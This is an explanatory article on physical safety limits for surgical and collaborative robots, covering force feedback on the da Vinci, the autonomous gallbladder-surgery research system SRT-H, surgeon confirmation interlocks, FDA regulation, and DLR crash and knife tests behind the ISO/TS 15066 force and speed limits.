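The best evidence that force feedback changes surgeons' behaviour comes from the laboratory. Servais and colleagues randomly assigned 29 surgeons with little robotic experience to sew artificial models and pig tissue with or without feedback. Those with feedback applied an average force of 1.96 newtons, compared with 2.53 for those without, and made half as many errors, such as fraying or breaking the thread. Some of the investigators worked for Intuitive.

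In real operations the effect looks similar, but the evidence is weaker. *Force in robotic thoracic surgery* (Kneuertz, Mostellar and colleagues, 2025), which has co-authors from Intuitive, analysed 444 chest operations by 73 surgeons. The median force was 1.79 newtons with feedback off and 1.32 on the high setting, about a quarter less. But the surgeons chose their own settings, and those who chose high may already have been gentler. The study also has no data on how the patients fared.

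Kneuertz and colleagues compare these forces with those in an experiment on dogs, in which forces above 2 newtons damaged the lung and liver. That experiment measured how hard the instrument gripped the tissue, which the da Vinci's sensors don't record. A surgeon could pull with less than 2 newtons and still crush a piece of lung between the instrument's jaws.

*Quantitative analysis of da Vinci 5 force feedback technology*, a small study of rectal surgery, reports a much larger effect for one type of forceps, with median peak force falling from 36 newtons with feedback off to 10 with it on. However, few of the operations had the feedback off, and Kneuertz and colleagues say the robot does not quantify forces above 6.5 newtons, so the two studies are hard to reconcile. The rectal study's term for the feedback, "safety brake", overstates what it does, because the surgeon still has to reduce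 the force.

Regulators have continued to approve the technology. The FDA issued a new clearance on 11 March 2026, and its *510(k) Clearance Letter* (2026) lists four forceps and two needle drivers. On 8 September, Intuitive (2026) announced European approval for its force feedback instruments. The robot's US clearance for certain heart operations, which the company announced in January in *Da Vinci 5 Cleared for Cardiac Procedures*, covers only instruments without force feedback.

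### Would a cap on force help?

Since the robot can measure force, its designers could also cap it. A software cap would be a written rule that relied on the sensor, while a clutch that slipped above a certain load would be a physical limit.

Either version could prevent some injuries. A cap of 10 newtons would stop a 36-newton pull from tearing the bowel, and might keep some instruments from breaking. It would be most useful when an instrument moved without a command, because the surgeon would not be expecting the force. But surgeons sometimes need to pull hard to hold an organ aside or press firmly on a bleeding vessel, and a cap low enough to protect the most delicate tissue would interfere with both.

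A cap on force would do much less to prevent cuts. If the scalpel from the opening example could push with only 2 newtons instead of 5, the pressure under its edge would fall from 100 megapascals to 40, which is still 8,000 times the pressure under the sponge. Cutting the wrong duct takes no more force than cutting the right one, whether the mistake is made by a surgeon or by a robot operating by itself. Force limits are better suited to factory arms working beside people, where the main danger is a blunt blow or a squeeze.

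Arcing and damaged tip covers featured in 193 of the 443 injury reports that Alemzadeh and colleagues linked to malfunctions. The resulting burns need hardly any force, so a cap on force would have prevented few if any of them.

Alemzadeh and colleagues suggest using a model of the patient's anatomy to set barriers that keep the instruments out of certain areas and prevent mistaken cuts. These would be programmed boundaries like Mako's, but around soft organs instead of bone. The software would also need information about which tissue the surgeon meant to cut, and on the da Vinci only the surgeon has that information.

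## Autonomous gallbladder surgery: when the wrong cut lies within every limit

With the da Vinci, a surgeon decides which tissue to cut. SRT-H, a research system from Johns Hopkins University and Stanford, leaves that decision to trained models, which move the arms of a da Vinci adapted for research. Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) report in *SRT-H* that the system completed one stage of a gallbladder removal without human help on all eight pig gallbladders they tried, which were outside the body.

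The gallbladder is a pouch under the liver that stores bile, a digestive fluid. The cystic duct connects it to the main channel that carries bile from the liver to the intestine. The lower part of that channel is the common bile duct. To remove the gallbladder, a surgeon closes the cystic duct and the nearby cystic artery with small metal clips, cuts through both, and peels the gallbladder off the liver. SRT-H does only the clipping and cutting.

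### Two models and 17 tasks

In SRT-H, a high-level model chooses the next step and puts it into words as an instruction, and a low-level model turns that instruction into movements of the instruments. The project's web page, *SRT-H* (2025), explains how the system deals with its own mistakes. The high-level model produces a task instruction, a correction such as "move the left gripper closer to me", and a flag. The low-level model receives the correction if the flag is on, and the task instruction otherwise.

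*ImitateCholec* (Hansen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes the 17 tasks and the training data. One arm grasps the neck of the gallbladder and pulls it to stretch the two tubes. The other arm puts three clips on the left-hand tube, returning to its starting position after each one, and then cuts between the second and third clips. It then does the same on the right-hand tube.

The training data consists of about 18,000 short recordings from 34 pig gallbladders. According to Hansen and colleagues, two research assistants without a clinical background gave the demonstrations after a surgical resident trained them. Some press accounts, including one by Electronics360, say instead that the system learned from videos of surgeons. In about 5,200 of the recordings, the assistants deliberately started with an instrument in a bad position and showed how to recover.

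To get many recordings from each gallbladder, the assistants used clips that didn't lock and stopped the scissors just short of cutting. They made a real cut only in the last repetition. The team then edited the movement data from the other repetitions to show the scissors closing.

Recovery matters because errors accumulate over a long sequence. If each task succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of completing all 17 is

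$$P = p^{17}$$

If each step has a 99% chance of success, the whole operation has only an 84% chance. In one of the project's videos, the clip applier goes around both tubes at once, and the high-level model corrects it before the clip closes. Without that correction, the error could have ruined the operation.

### What the eight gallbladders tested

The team also changed the starting position of the instruments and added dye that looked like blood, and SRT-H still worked. Axel Krieger, who led the project, told The Robot Report that it was "a proof of concept". Electronics360 reports that the robot took longer than a human surgeon but achieved comparable results.

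Eight successes out of eight is impressive for a task this long, but it is weak evidence about safety. A system that failed in 31% of operations would still have about a 5% chance of succeeding eight times in a row. A version with only one camera did less well. *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* (2025) reports that version's results for three attempts at each of three tasks. It placed the first clip every time, but failed once at the third clip and once at cutting the cystic duct.

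People had also done much of the difficult work beforehand. In a real operation, the surgeon has to clear away fat and connective tissue until they can see only two structures entering the gallbladder. Surgeons use this view, called the critical view of safety, to make sure they clip the right tubes. Hansen and colleagues did this dissection by hand before recording. They also excluded about 10% of the gallbladders because of abnormal anatomy, such as an artery that crossed the duct.

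The task names refer to a "left tube" and a "right tube", which Hansen and colleagues say are "typically" the cystic duct and the cystic artery. Nordqvist (2026), in *Surgical robots are gaining autonomy, but surgeons still run the operating room*, says that SRT-H identified ducts and arteries. That gives SRT-H too much credit, because a model could succeed by telling left from right in specimens that people had dissected and selected in this way.

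The specimens probably didn't include the common bile duct, so the robot couldn't have cut it by mistake. The cystic duct ended in an opening, which the team clamped to stop bile from running out. The experiment shows that a learned model can handle the instruments and recover from small slips, but not that it could avoid the injury surgeons worry about most in this operation.

### Learned surgery in live animals

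Robots that follow hand-written programs had already stitched intestine in live animals, under supervision and with markers on the tissue. A learned model has now cut tissue in live animals too. Yee, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution*, attached sensors to a surgeon's ordinary hand-held instruments and recorded 849 usable demonstrations of appendix removal on four live rabbits. They trained a model on the recordings and used it to control two general-purpose robot arms, one holding an instrument that cuts with electric current.

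The model completed the operation in three of four other rabbits, taking 15 to 34 seconds each time. In the fourth, a safety program stopped one arm when a joint reached its limit, before the model had done anything, and the surgeon finished by hand. All four rabbits were alive a week later.

The team had trained another model to recognise the stage of the operation from the video, but in the live animals its output matched the surgeon's judgement only 25% of the time. The surgeon therefore still told the robot by keypress when to move from grasping to lifting to cutting.

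Yee and colleagues also found that a model could get better at copying the surgeon while becoming more dangerous. They retrained different amounts of the part of the model that interprets images and compared the resulting versions in a simulator. As they retrained more of it, the model's average error in predicting the recorded movements fell slightly, from 0.152 to 0.142, but the share of runs in which an instrument strained dangerously at the entry point rose from 6% to 69%. Choosing a version by its prediction error alone would therefore have meant choosing the most dangerous one. The percentages are rough because each version had only 16 runs, but a difference that large is very unlikely to be chance.

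Humanoid robots have also removed gallbladders from two live pigs, but a surgeon controlled them from a console, according to *In vivo feasibility study of humanoid robots in surgery* (2026). In people, robots that cut soft tissue by themselves still follow a surgeon-approved plan, as the AquaBeam does. Nordqvist cites a May 2026 review that found more advanced autonomy in soft tissue had been used only in animals and on tissue outside the body.

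### Two ducts and one clip applier

Removing the gallbladder involves clipping the cystic duct. If the surgeon clips the common bile duct instead, the clip blocks the flow of bile from the liver. If the surgeon also cuts that duct, bile leaks into the abdomen. In severe cases another surgeon has to join what is left of the duct to the intestine.

Surgeons still make this mistake, though rarely. *The difficult laparoscopic cholecystectomy*, a review of keyhole gallbladder removal, puts the rate of major bile duct injury at 0.1% in planned operations and 0.3% in emergencies, or 0.4% and 0.8% when minor injuries are included. Surgeons in the United States remove more than 750,000 gallbladders a year, so the rates for major injury imply between 750 and 2,250 cases annually. The review also cites an estimate that a third to a half of surgeons in the United States and British Columbia have caused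 at least one.

The rate has fallen as surgeons have gained experience with the keyhole method. *Validation of the new "Brandenburg Acute Bile Duct (BABD) injury classification" system* cites an analysis of 307,788 operations in which it dropped from 0.69% in the late 1990s to 0.22% in the early 2010s.

Suppose a designer wants a robot that can clip the cystic duct but is physically incapable of clipping the common bile duct. Limits on force or speed can't achieve this, because clipping either duct takes the same force and speed. The designer can't remove the tool either, because the robot needs it to clip the cystic duct. Only the location differs, perhaps by a centimetre or two, and that distance falls to zero where the ducts join.

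The Probot's frame did limit where the robot could cut, but the prostate stays fairly still. The bile ducts lie in different places in different patients, and they move when the surgeon lifts the gallbladder. Pulling it in the wrong direction can line up the two ducts so that they look like one. A hard stop between them would have to be set during the operation, after somebody had identified the ducts, and if that person was wrong, the stop would hold the robot at the wrong duct.

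Physical limits are still useful here. Weak motors can keep the arm from tearing the liver, and the da Vinci's fixed pivot protects the abdominal wall. But under the worst-command test, any robot that can perform this operation can also cause the operation's most feared injury.

Surgeons have an option closer to inherently safe design. If they can't identify the ducts, they can cut across the gallbladder itself, well away from the common bile duct, and leave the lowest part in place. This makes injury to the common bile duct less likely but raises other risks, such as a bile leak or stones in the part left behind. Deciding when to stop looking for the cystic duct also takes judgement, and a robot doing this operation could still reach the common bile duct.

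### Smaller and better tools

The common bile duct is usually wider than the cystic duct, so a designer could try a clip that fits only the cystic duct. If a patient's cystic duct is 3 millimetres wide and the common bile duct is 6, a clip that can close ducts up to 4 millimetres wide will not fully close the wrong duct.

This might prevent some injuries, but duct sizes overlap between patients. Inflammation or a stone can widen the cystic duct, and some people have a narrow common bile duct. To choose the clip, somebody would need to measure both ducts in each patient, which would require telling them apart first. A clip that is too small can also damage a wide duct by pinching one side of it. Scissors can injure a duct with a partial cut, so they don't need to fit around it.

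More precise instruments don't solve the problem either. *Patient Complexity and Bile Duct Injury After Robotic-Assisted vs Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy* (Mullens, Sheskey and colleagues, 2025) examined the records of 737,908 older Americans. Bile duct injuries that needed surgical repair followed 0.72% of operations with a surgeon-controlled robot, compared with 0.23% of ordinary keyhole operations. Harder cases don't seem to explain the gap, because low-risk patients in the robot group were injured more often (0.47%) than high-risk patients in the ordinary group (0.33%).

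The study was not a randomised trial, and Mullens and colleagues suggest that many surgeons were still learning to use the robot, often by operating on gallbladders. So the robot itself may not be to blame. But its jointed wrists and steady movements weren't enough to prevent the injury, probably because surgeons usually cause it by mistaking one duct for the other rather than by being clumsy.

### Forbidden regions drawn from imaging

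A programmed boundary around the common bile duct, like Mako's boundary around bone, would stop an instrument that slipped or overshot. To place that boundary, the software needs the duct's current position, which changes as the robot pulls on the tissue. A scan from the day before shows how the ducts branch, but not where they are once the gallbladder has been lifted. Surgeons can get a current picture by injecting a dye that shows up on X-rays or glows under infrared light, though inflamed tissue can hide the glow.

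The boundary also needs a margin for error. Suppose the software locates the duct it protects to within 2 millimetres, the tissue can move 2 millimetres before the picture updates, and the arm can be off by 1 millimetre. The boundary must then be 5 millimetres from that duct. If the cystic duct is 20 millimetres long and leads straight away from the junction, about 15 millimetres remain for the clips and the cut. If it is only 5 millimetres long, no room remains, and the robot has to stop or somebody has to switch the boundary off. The boundary therefore works best in patients with ordinary anatomy, who are already in less danger.

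A boundary meant to keep the instruments away from the common bile duct gives no protection if the software confuses that duct with the cystic duct. It would then block the instruments from the cystic duct and let them reach the common bile duct. The boundary enforces a decision about which duct is which, and a surgeon or a trained model has to make that decision.

### Asking a surgeon to confirm

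The robot could also wait for a surgeon's approval before every step that is hard to undo. SRT-H's sequence has six clips and two cuts, so the surgeon would approve eight steps, which seems manageable.

Approval could be a real interlock if the surgeon's button closed the power circuit of the motor that shuts the jaws. The circuit should also lock the arm while the jaws close. Otherwise the arm could move 10 millimetres after the surgeon had approved and place the clip somewhere else. Even then, the arm could tear a duct by moving between approvals.

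The system in the rabbit experiment switched on the cutting current only when five conditions were met. The model's request had to be strong enough and come twice in a row, the jaws of the cutting instrument had to be closed, the system had to be armed, and an operator interlock had to permit the current. Only the operator could independently check whether the jaws were holding the appendix. The other four conditions could be met just as easily with a piece of bowel between the jaws.

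The surgeon could identify the duct instead of the software, but the injury rates above come from operations in which surgeons already do this. Having the surgeon check the robot's choice helps most when the two make different mistakes. Suppose the robot picks the wrong duct in one operation in 100, and the surgeon misses one in ten of those errors. The injury rate is then one in 1,000, about the same as for planned operations today. If the surgeon misses half of the errors, because the same confusing anatomy misleads both, the rate rises to one in 200.

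Approval can also become a habit, as pressing "P" did for the operators of the Therac-25. A surgeon supervising five gallbladder operations a day would approve 40 steps, nearly all of them correct, and might start paying less attention. It may work better for the surgeon to operate while software that recognises anatomy warns of likely mistakes. According to the review that Nordqvist cites, such assistance is likely to arrive before autonomous surgery.

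Confirmation by the surgeon still looks like the most promising of these safeguards, mainly because it is the only one that involves someone who may know which duct is which. Its value depends on how well the surgeon can see and how carefully they look.

### Levels of surgical autonomy

*Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots* uses a five-level scale. The review counted 49 robots that the FDA had cleared for sale by December 2023. The descriptions of levels 4 and 5 below are based on *Artificial Intelligence in Oncologic Thoracic Surgery*.

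| Level | Name | What the robot does | Cleared robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Robot assistance | Moves only under the surgeon's continuous control | 42 |
| 2 | Task autonomy | Carries out preprogrammed actions for a specific task | 4 |
| 3 | Conditional autonomy | Also generates a plan for the individual patient, which the surgeon approves | 3 |
| 4 | High autonomy | Performs whole procedures with minimal human intervention | 0 |
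| 5 | Full autonomy | Operates with no human involvement | 0 |

The AquaBeam is at level 2. The three robots at level 3 mill bone, take needle samples from the prostate, and harvest hair follicles for transplants. *Artificial Intelligence in Minimally Invasive and Robotic Gastrointestinal Surgery* uses a scale that starts at 0 and puts most commercial robots at level 0.

SRT-H, which is not cleared for patients, is hard to assign to a level of autonomy. It carries out a long sequence of actions and chooses its own corrections, which goes beyond level 2, but it covers only one stage of an operation. Kim and colleagues call this "step-level autonomy".

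The levels describe how much the robot does without the surgeon, which is a poor guide to how much damage it could do. A da Vinci robot at level 1 can cut the common bile duct, while a hair-transplant robot at level 3 works only on the scalp. According to the review, risk depends on the procedure.

The FDA recognised machine learning in only two of these 49 robots, where it helped with tasks such as registration and moving the camera. Only 19 of the 49 had accompanying data from clinical tests. Most reached the market through a route that requires the maker to show that a new device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. This is reasonable for a slightly better version of the same robot, but less reassuring if a series of small changes ends in a robot that chooses which duct to clip. The review mentions speculation that the FDA will require its strictest form of approval at levels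 4 and 5, which would take longer and cost more.

### The FDA's draft guidance and workshop

In September 2026 the FDA published draft guidance on what applications to sell surgical robots should include. The 50-page document covers system delays, control of the instruments' movement and position, software, cybersecurity, clinical data and training, among other topics (Kelly, 2026, *FDA issues draft guidance for surgical robots*). The FDA has made finishing the guidance a priority for the fiscal year that began in October (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*).

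Criteria for delay and position control matter a great deal for a robot that copies a surgeon's hands, especially when the surgeon is in another city. They concern whether the instrument promptly goes where it is commanded to go. A robot could meet very strict criteria and still clip the common bile duct if the command was wrong.

Industry and patient groups want the FDA to limit the cybersecurity requirements in its guidance on robotic surgery devices, bring the document into line with its other guidance, and answer questions about animal testing and simulation, the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society (RAPS) reports in *Key groups ask FDA for limits, flexibility in robotic surgery device guidance*.

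Simulation matters for autonomous robots because real operations are a slow way to measure rare injuries. To show with 95% confidence that a robot injures the bile duct in fewer than 0.2% of operations, a company would need about 1,500 operations in a row without an injury. A simulator could easily run that many, but it would have to reproduce failures accurately. *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* tested a simulator that generates video of what a surgical robot's movements would lead to. On sewing tasks it overestimated the success rate by 14 percentage points on average, sometimes showing a needle snapping into a gripper that had missed it. In simulated runs of the one-camera version of SRT-H, the failures included scissors cutting the wrong tube. The simulator can therefore represent the error that matters, but because it tends to turn failures into successes, it is a risky basis for claiming that the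 error is rare.

On 2 and 3 December the FDA held a public workshop on robots with autonomous functions and robots that surgeons operate remotely. Its announcement, *Evaluating Benefit-Risk in Robotic Medical Devices with Autonomous or Remote Teleoperation Capabilities* (2026), invited manufacturers, health professionals, patients and the public to describe their experience, to help the agency weigh the devices' benefits and risks. According to RAPS's *FDA robotic medical device workshop focuses on safety and promise*, the FDA has authorised more than 50 robotic systems. Since 2015 the agency had preferred the term "robotically-assisted surgical devices", on the grounds that every system it had cleared needed a surgeon's direct and continuous control.

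## Collaborative robot arms: crash tests and limits on force

A robot that packs boxes or hands parts to a worker doesn't need to injure anybody to do its job, so its force and speed can be limited much more than a surgical robot's. Over the past two decades, manufacturers have developed light arms for this kind of work, known as collaborative robots or cobots. Unlike the original cobots of Peshkin and Colgate, these arms are moved by motors. They work without a fence, and people may touch them by accident or on purpose.

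Much of the evidence on how hard a collaborative robot arm can safely hit somebody comes from crash tests at the German Aerospace Center (DLR), led by the engineer Sami Haddadin. In *Safety Evaluation of Physical Human-Robot Interaction via Crash-Testing*, Haddadin, Albu-Schäffer and Hirzinger set the goal that a robot built to work with people must "under no circumstances pose a threat to the human operator".

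### Robots against a dummy's head

The team took DLR's arm, the Lightweight Robot III, to a crash-test centre run by the German automobile club ADAC. The arm weighs 14 kilograms and reaches 1.1 metres. It struck a standard car-crash dummy at speeds from 0.2 to 2 metres per second, while sensors recorded the loads on the dummy's head, neck and chest. Haddadin, Albu-Schäffer and Hirzinger (2009), in *Requirements for Safe Robots*, report that every reading fell in the lowest quarter of the range that European car tests rate as safest.

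They then tested three industrial robots weighing 54, 235 and 2,350 kilograms. Certified crash tests are expensive, so these robots hit a simplified head that the team had built to give the same readings as the crash-test dummy.

The main measure was the Head Injury Criterion, a score that car-safety engineers calculate from the head's acceleration. *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, by Haddadin, Albu-Schäffer and Hirzinger, includes a chart that puts the chance of serious injury at 5% for a score of 650 and 20% for 1,000. At speeds up to 2 metres per second, no robot scored above about 70. Even the heaviest one, moving at 3.7 metres per second, scored 246, which corresponds to a 3.6% chance of serious injury.

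The 54-kilogram robot scored lower than DLR's much lighter arm because its tool was on a mount that broke away on contact, so only 1.4 kilograms of metal hit the head instead of the whole arm. The mount is a physical limit much like the slipping clutch suggested earlier for the da Vinci.

After the dummy tests, the team had the lightweight arm hit a human volunteer. It struck the chest, abdomen and shoulder at up to 2.7 metres per second, the arm's top speed, and the head at up to 1.5 metres per second. The arm was programmed to carry on after contact instead of stopping, but the volunteer was not injured. The blows to the body come close to testing the worst command the arm could be given, since it was moving as fast as it could and the software did nothing to soften the impact. But they involved only one person, who had room to move backwards.

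### Why a heavier robot is hardly worse

The team had not expected the score to stop rising as robots got heavier, but at the same speed, the 2,350-kilogram robot scored about the same as the 235-kilogram one.

A simple model of a collision explains the result. It treats the robot and the head as two masses with a spring between them, which represents the skin and bone at the point of contact. The robot's mass in the model is its effective mass, meaning the mass the arm presents at the point and in the direction of contact. For DLR's arm this was about 4 kilograms, because most of the arm's weight was not moving directly towards the head. The highest force during the collision is

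$$F_{max} = v\sqrt{k\,\frac{m_R\,m_H}{m_R+m_H}}$$

where *v* is the speed of the robot, *k* the stiffness of the spring, *m*R the effective mass of the robot and *m*H that of the head. The fraction under the root is the *reduced mass*, which is always smaller than the lighter of the two masses. As the robot gets heavier, the reduced mass approaches the mass of the head and then has nowhere further to go.

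When it hits a 4.5-kilogram human head, the DLR arm already produces 69% of the force that an infinitely heavy robot would produce at the same speed. Haddadin and colleagues compare being hit by an infinitely heavy robot to walking into a wall. At 2 metres per second, a brisk walking pace, the collision hurts but is unlikely to kill anyone. Car-crash tests usually begin at about five times that speed.

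The effect of speed has no such ceiling, since the force is proportional to speed. A springy joint can store energy and release it suddenly, so the arm can move faster than its motor could drive it directly. Haddadin and colleagues conclude that in the worst case springy joints, which some engineers had proposed as a safety feature, can be more dangerous than stiff ones.

### Broken bones in the face

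The Head Injury Criterion measures the risk of severe head injuries in car crashes. It does not predict broken cheekbones and jaws well, because they take much less force. The forces in the robot crash tests were high enough to break some facial bones.

The upper jaw breaks at about 660 newtons and has a stiffness of roughly 100 newtons per millimetre. With these values and the same 4.5-kilogram head, the formula gives a breaking speed of about 1.4 metres per second for DLR's arm and 1.0 for a very heavy robot. Haddadin and colleagues likewise estimate that a heavy robot could break most facial bones at between 0.5 and 1 metre per second. The forehead is much stronger and can withstand impacts at about 2 metres per second.

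The team made these estimates deliberately pessimistic by using the highest stiffness values for bone it found in the literature, and thought the results might overstate the danger by a factor of about two. Even so, a robot with an excellent head injury score can still break somebody's jaw.

### Clamping

The results above apply to a person who is free to move. If a wall or table is behind the person's head, the head can't recoil, and the robot keeps pushing until its kinetic energy is spent or its motors stop it. This is called clamping. Haddadin and colleagues cite a report by the United Auto Workers, an American trade union, indicating that clamping accounts for most injuries from robots.

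The team simulated clamping at 2 metres per second instead of testing it on dummies. In the table, the column for a free head comes from the formula above, and the forces on a clamped head come from the team's simulations:

| Weight of robot | Effective mass | Force on a free head, as a share of the maximum | Force on a clamped upper jaw | Force on a clamped forehead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 kg | 4 kg | 69% | 1,200 N | 3,500 N |
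| 54 kg | 12 kg | 85% | 2,200 N | 6,900 N |
| 235 kg | 67 kg | 97% | 5,100 N | 16,300 N |
| 2,350 kg | 1,870 kg | almost 100% | 23,600 N | 86,300 N |

As the mass of the robot increases, the force on a free head levels off, but the force on a clamped head keeps growing. All four simulated robots would break the upper jaw, and all but the lightest would break the forehead, even though they braked as hard as they could after contact. Large robots take longer to stop, so DLR's *Safe Robots* (2007) singles them out as a clamping hazard.

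The results for the chest follow the same pattern. In the simulation, the lightweight arm compressed a clamped chest by 14 millimetres, which would probably cause no injury. The heaviest robot compressed it by more than 220 millimetres, about the full depth of an adult's chest, which would be fatal. Making an arm lighter therefore greatly reduces the danger to someone pinned against something, but has little effect on the danger to a head that is free to move.

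### The straightening elbow

A light arm with weak motors can still crush somebody if it is nearly straight. People use the same effect when they brace their back against a wall and push a heavy wardrobe by straightening their legs. In an arm with two sections of equal length *L*, an elbow motor with a torque *τ* can push along the line from the shoulder to the hand with a force of

$$F = \frac{\tau}{L\sin\alpha}$$

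where *α* is the angle between each section and that line. If each section is half a metre long and the torque is 100 newton-metres, the arm pushes with 400 newtons when *α* is 30 degrees and about 2,300 when it is 5 degrees. As the arm straightens, the force has no upper limit in theory, although in practice something bends or breaks. A weak motor is a physical limit on torque, but it does not by itself limit the force at the hand.

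Haddadin and colleagues worked out that DLR's arm can break a person's upper jaw if it traps their head within 27 centimetres of its fully stretched position. Software that detects the contact and stops the arm reduces that distance to about 2 centimetres. The team also suggests preventing the arm from straightening fully, which would hardly restrict its normal work. Software could enforce this limit, but a mechanical stop in the elbow would enforce it whatever the software commanded.

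### Detecting a collision

DLR's arm has a sensor in each joint that measures twisting force. If the force differs from the software's prediction, the software treats this as a collision and can stop the arm, let it go slack or make it back away.

For a hard blow to the head, this reaction comes too late. Haddadin, Albu-Schäffer and colleagues explain in *Collision Detection and Reaction* that such an impact lasts only 4 to 10 milliseconds, and that the motors can't take the energy out of the arm in that time. In the crash tests, even a nearly instant signal from a sensor at the tip made no difference to the injury scores, which depended on the arm's speed, effective mass and covering.

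Padding helps because it is already in place when the arm hits someone. In *Designing Optimally Safe Robot Surface Properties for Minimizing the Stress Characteristics*, Park, Haddadin and colleagues modelled the stress on the skin and found that the thickness and softness of the padding matter most. Rounding the arm's surface also helps, although increasing the radius beyond about 10 centimetres adds little. Padding passes the worst-command test as long as nobody removes it and it is thick enough not to be squashed flat.

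Collision detection is more useful for softer parts of the body, where force builds up more slowly. In Haddadin and colleagues' tests, it reduced the force on the arm and chest. It also stopped the robot from continuing to bend the dummy's neck after the first impact.

### Power and force limiting

In 2016, ISO published ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification that gives factories a rule for how fast a robot arm may move near people. It describes four ways for people and robots to share a workspace. Only one, power and force limiting, allows contact with a moving robot, and only if the force and pressure stay below the limits set for each part of the body.

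Nobody can program a robot with a force limit for a collision that has not happened yet, so the specification converts the force into a maximum speed. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, set out the reasoning, which uses the same two masses and spring as the crash-test model:

1. The robot approaches with speed *v*, and the body part is at rest. The robot slows down and the body part speeds up until both are moving at the same speed. The tissue is then at its most compressed.
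2. By that moment, the two masses together have lost an amount of energy equal to ½*μv*², where *μ* is the reduced mass.
3. This energy has gone into compressing the tissue. A spring with stiffness *k* that pushes back with force *F* stores an energy of *F*²/2*k*.
4. Setting the two energies equal, with *F* at its permitted maximum, gives the highest permitted speed.

$$v_{max} = \frac{F_{max}}{\sqrt{\mu k}}, \qquad \mu = \frac{m_R\,m_H}{m_R+m_H}$$

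It makes no difference whether the robot then bounces off or stays in contact, because the force on the tissue has already peaked.

If a robot has an effective mass of 5 kilograms and a permitted force of 280 newtons, its speed limit depends on which part of the body it might hit. For a hand with an effective mass of 0.6 kilograms and a stiffness of 75 newtons per millimetre, the reduced mass is 0.54 kilograms and the limit is 1.4 metres per second. For a chest with an effective mass of 40 kilograms and a stiffness of 25 newtons per millimetre, the reduced mass is 4.4 kilograms and the limit is 0.84 metres per second.

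The hand has a higher speed limit than the chest, even though it is three times as stiff, because it is light and the robot can easily knock it aside. For the Panda, a commercial arm with an effective mass of about 5.5 kilograms, Zanella and colleagues' figures give limits of about 2.0 metres per second for the hand and 0.88 for the chest.

### A hand that cannot move away

When a body part is clamped, such as a hand trapped against a table, its mass counts as infinite in the formula. The reduced mass is then the robot's mass, and the hand's lightness no longer lowers it.

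ISO/TS 15066 does have stricter limits for slow, sustained contact, including clamping, and for most of the body they are half those for a brief impact. But Zanella and colleagues point out that it still calculates the speed as though the body part could move away. With the same inputs as before, the maximum speeds for the 5-kilogram robot are as follows:

| Type of contact | Permitted force | Hand | Chest |
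|---|---|---|---|
| Brief impact, free to move away | 280 N | 1.40 m/s | 0.84 m/s |
| Sustained contact, calculated as ISO does | 140 N | 0.70 m/s | 0.42 m/s |
| Sustained contact, calculated for a clamped body part | 140 N | 0.23 m/s | 0.40 m/s |

ISO's method works well enough for the chest, which is heavy and hardly moves, but for the hand it allows three times the speed it should. A robot that hit a clamped hand at 0.70 metres per second would press on it with about 430 newtons, when the limit is 140. This looks like a weakness in the specification, because the hand is the body part most often near a collaborative robot. Zanella and colleagues found similar gaps for the neck and arms.

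The specification also roughly estimates the robot's effective mass as half the mass of its moving parts, plus the load. The true figure depends on how the arm is bent and which way it is moving. Experiments that Zanella and colleagues cite found that the estimate is often too high, which slows the robot unnecessarily, but in some positions it is too low, which lets the robot move too fast.

### Where the pain limits come from

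The permitted forces and pressures come mainly from a University of Mainz study in which researchers pressed on 29 places on the bodies of 100 healthy adults, slowly increasing the pressure until it started to hurt. The limits also draw on earlier recommendations from German workplace insurers.

Pain is a sensible place to set the limit, because it usually begins well before injury and researchers can measure it in volunteers. They can't ethically injure volunteers, so injury data comes from corpses, dummies and reconstructed accidents, and it is much better for severe injuries than for minor ones.

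The study is a limited basis for rules about collisions because the volunteers felt a slow push, whereas most accidental contact is a sudden knock. ISO/TS 15066 accounts for this by doubling the permitted force for contacts shorter than half a second, except on the face and skull. Other experiments support at least that much extra tolerance, but a single factor for nearly the whole body is crude. The specification states that its data is limited and may need revising. Results from healthy adults are also a poor guide to the tolerance of children or frail older people, who may be near a robot outside a factory.

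Pain is also an imperfect warning of injury. Park and colleagues note that the two are not directly related, and Zanella and colleagues add that pain depends on how concentrated the force of an impact is as well as on the impact's energy. A needle can cause sharp pain with the same energy that a foam ball delivers harmlessly.

The DLR team thought the older rules were far too strict for blunt impacts. The 2006 edition of ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, required a robot working with people to limit its speed to 0.25 metres per second, its power to 80 watts or its force to 150 newtons. Haddadin and colleagues argued that these numbers had no basis in measurements of injury. Their volunteer took blows to the chest at more than ten times the speed limit.

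The newer pain limits are still cautious for most of the body. The chest limit, 0.84 metres per second, is less than a third of the speed the volunteer withstood. Because of this margin, an arm that exceeds its limit when the software fails may hurt somebody without injuring them, at least if the arm is light and blunt and the person can move away.

### A blade within the force limit

A blade can cut with a force far below these limits, as the scalpel in the opening example did. If the permitted 280 newtons are spread over 1 square centimetre of skin, the pressure is 2.8 megapascals. A blade pressed with 10 newtons, 28 times less force, along an edge with an area of 0.1 square millimetres produces 100 megapascals, about 36 times the pressure.

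Keeping the blade's pressure down to 2.8 megapascals would mean limiting the force to 0.28 newtons, about the weight of a sheet of cardboard. The permitted speed is proportional to the permitted force, so the limit for the chest would fall from 0.84 metres per second to less than 1 millimetre per second, and no factory would buy a robot that slow.

These pressures are only a rough guide, because the contact area of a knife is too small to measure reliably. Forensic researchers therefore measure the force needed to push a knife through the skin. Haddadin and colleagues cite average forces of 76.5 newtons for bare skin and 173.2 newtons for skin under three layers of clothing. A robot that kept to the 150-newton limit in the 2006 standard could therefore push a knife through a person's bare skin.

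### The knife tests

The DLR team later tested what its lightweight arm could do with sharp tools. *Experimental Safety Study on Soft-tissue Injury in Robotics* (Haddadin, Albu-Schäffer and colleagues, 2011) describes the experiments and possible countermeasures. The team glued a scalpel, a kitchen knife, a steak knife, scissors and a screwdriver into rigid mountings so that nothing would give way and soften the blow. The arm then stabbed a block of silicone and a dead pig's leg, and also cut the leg.

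In one test on silicone, the kitchen knife moved at 0.25 metres per second, the speed that the 2006 standard recommended for robots working with people. It went in 35 millimetres before a mechanism meant to protect the robot stopped it, and the force reached 220 newtons. A stab that deep could reach a person's heart through the chest, according to Live Science's *Knife-Wielding Robots Could Soon Invade the Kitchen*.

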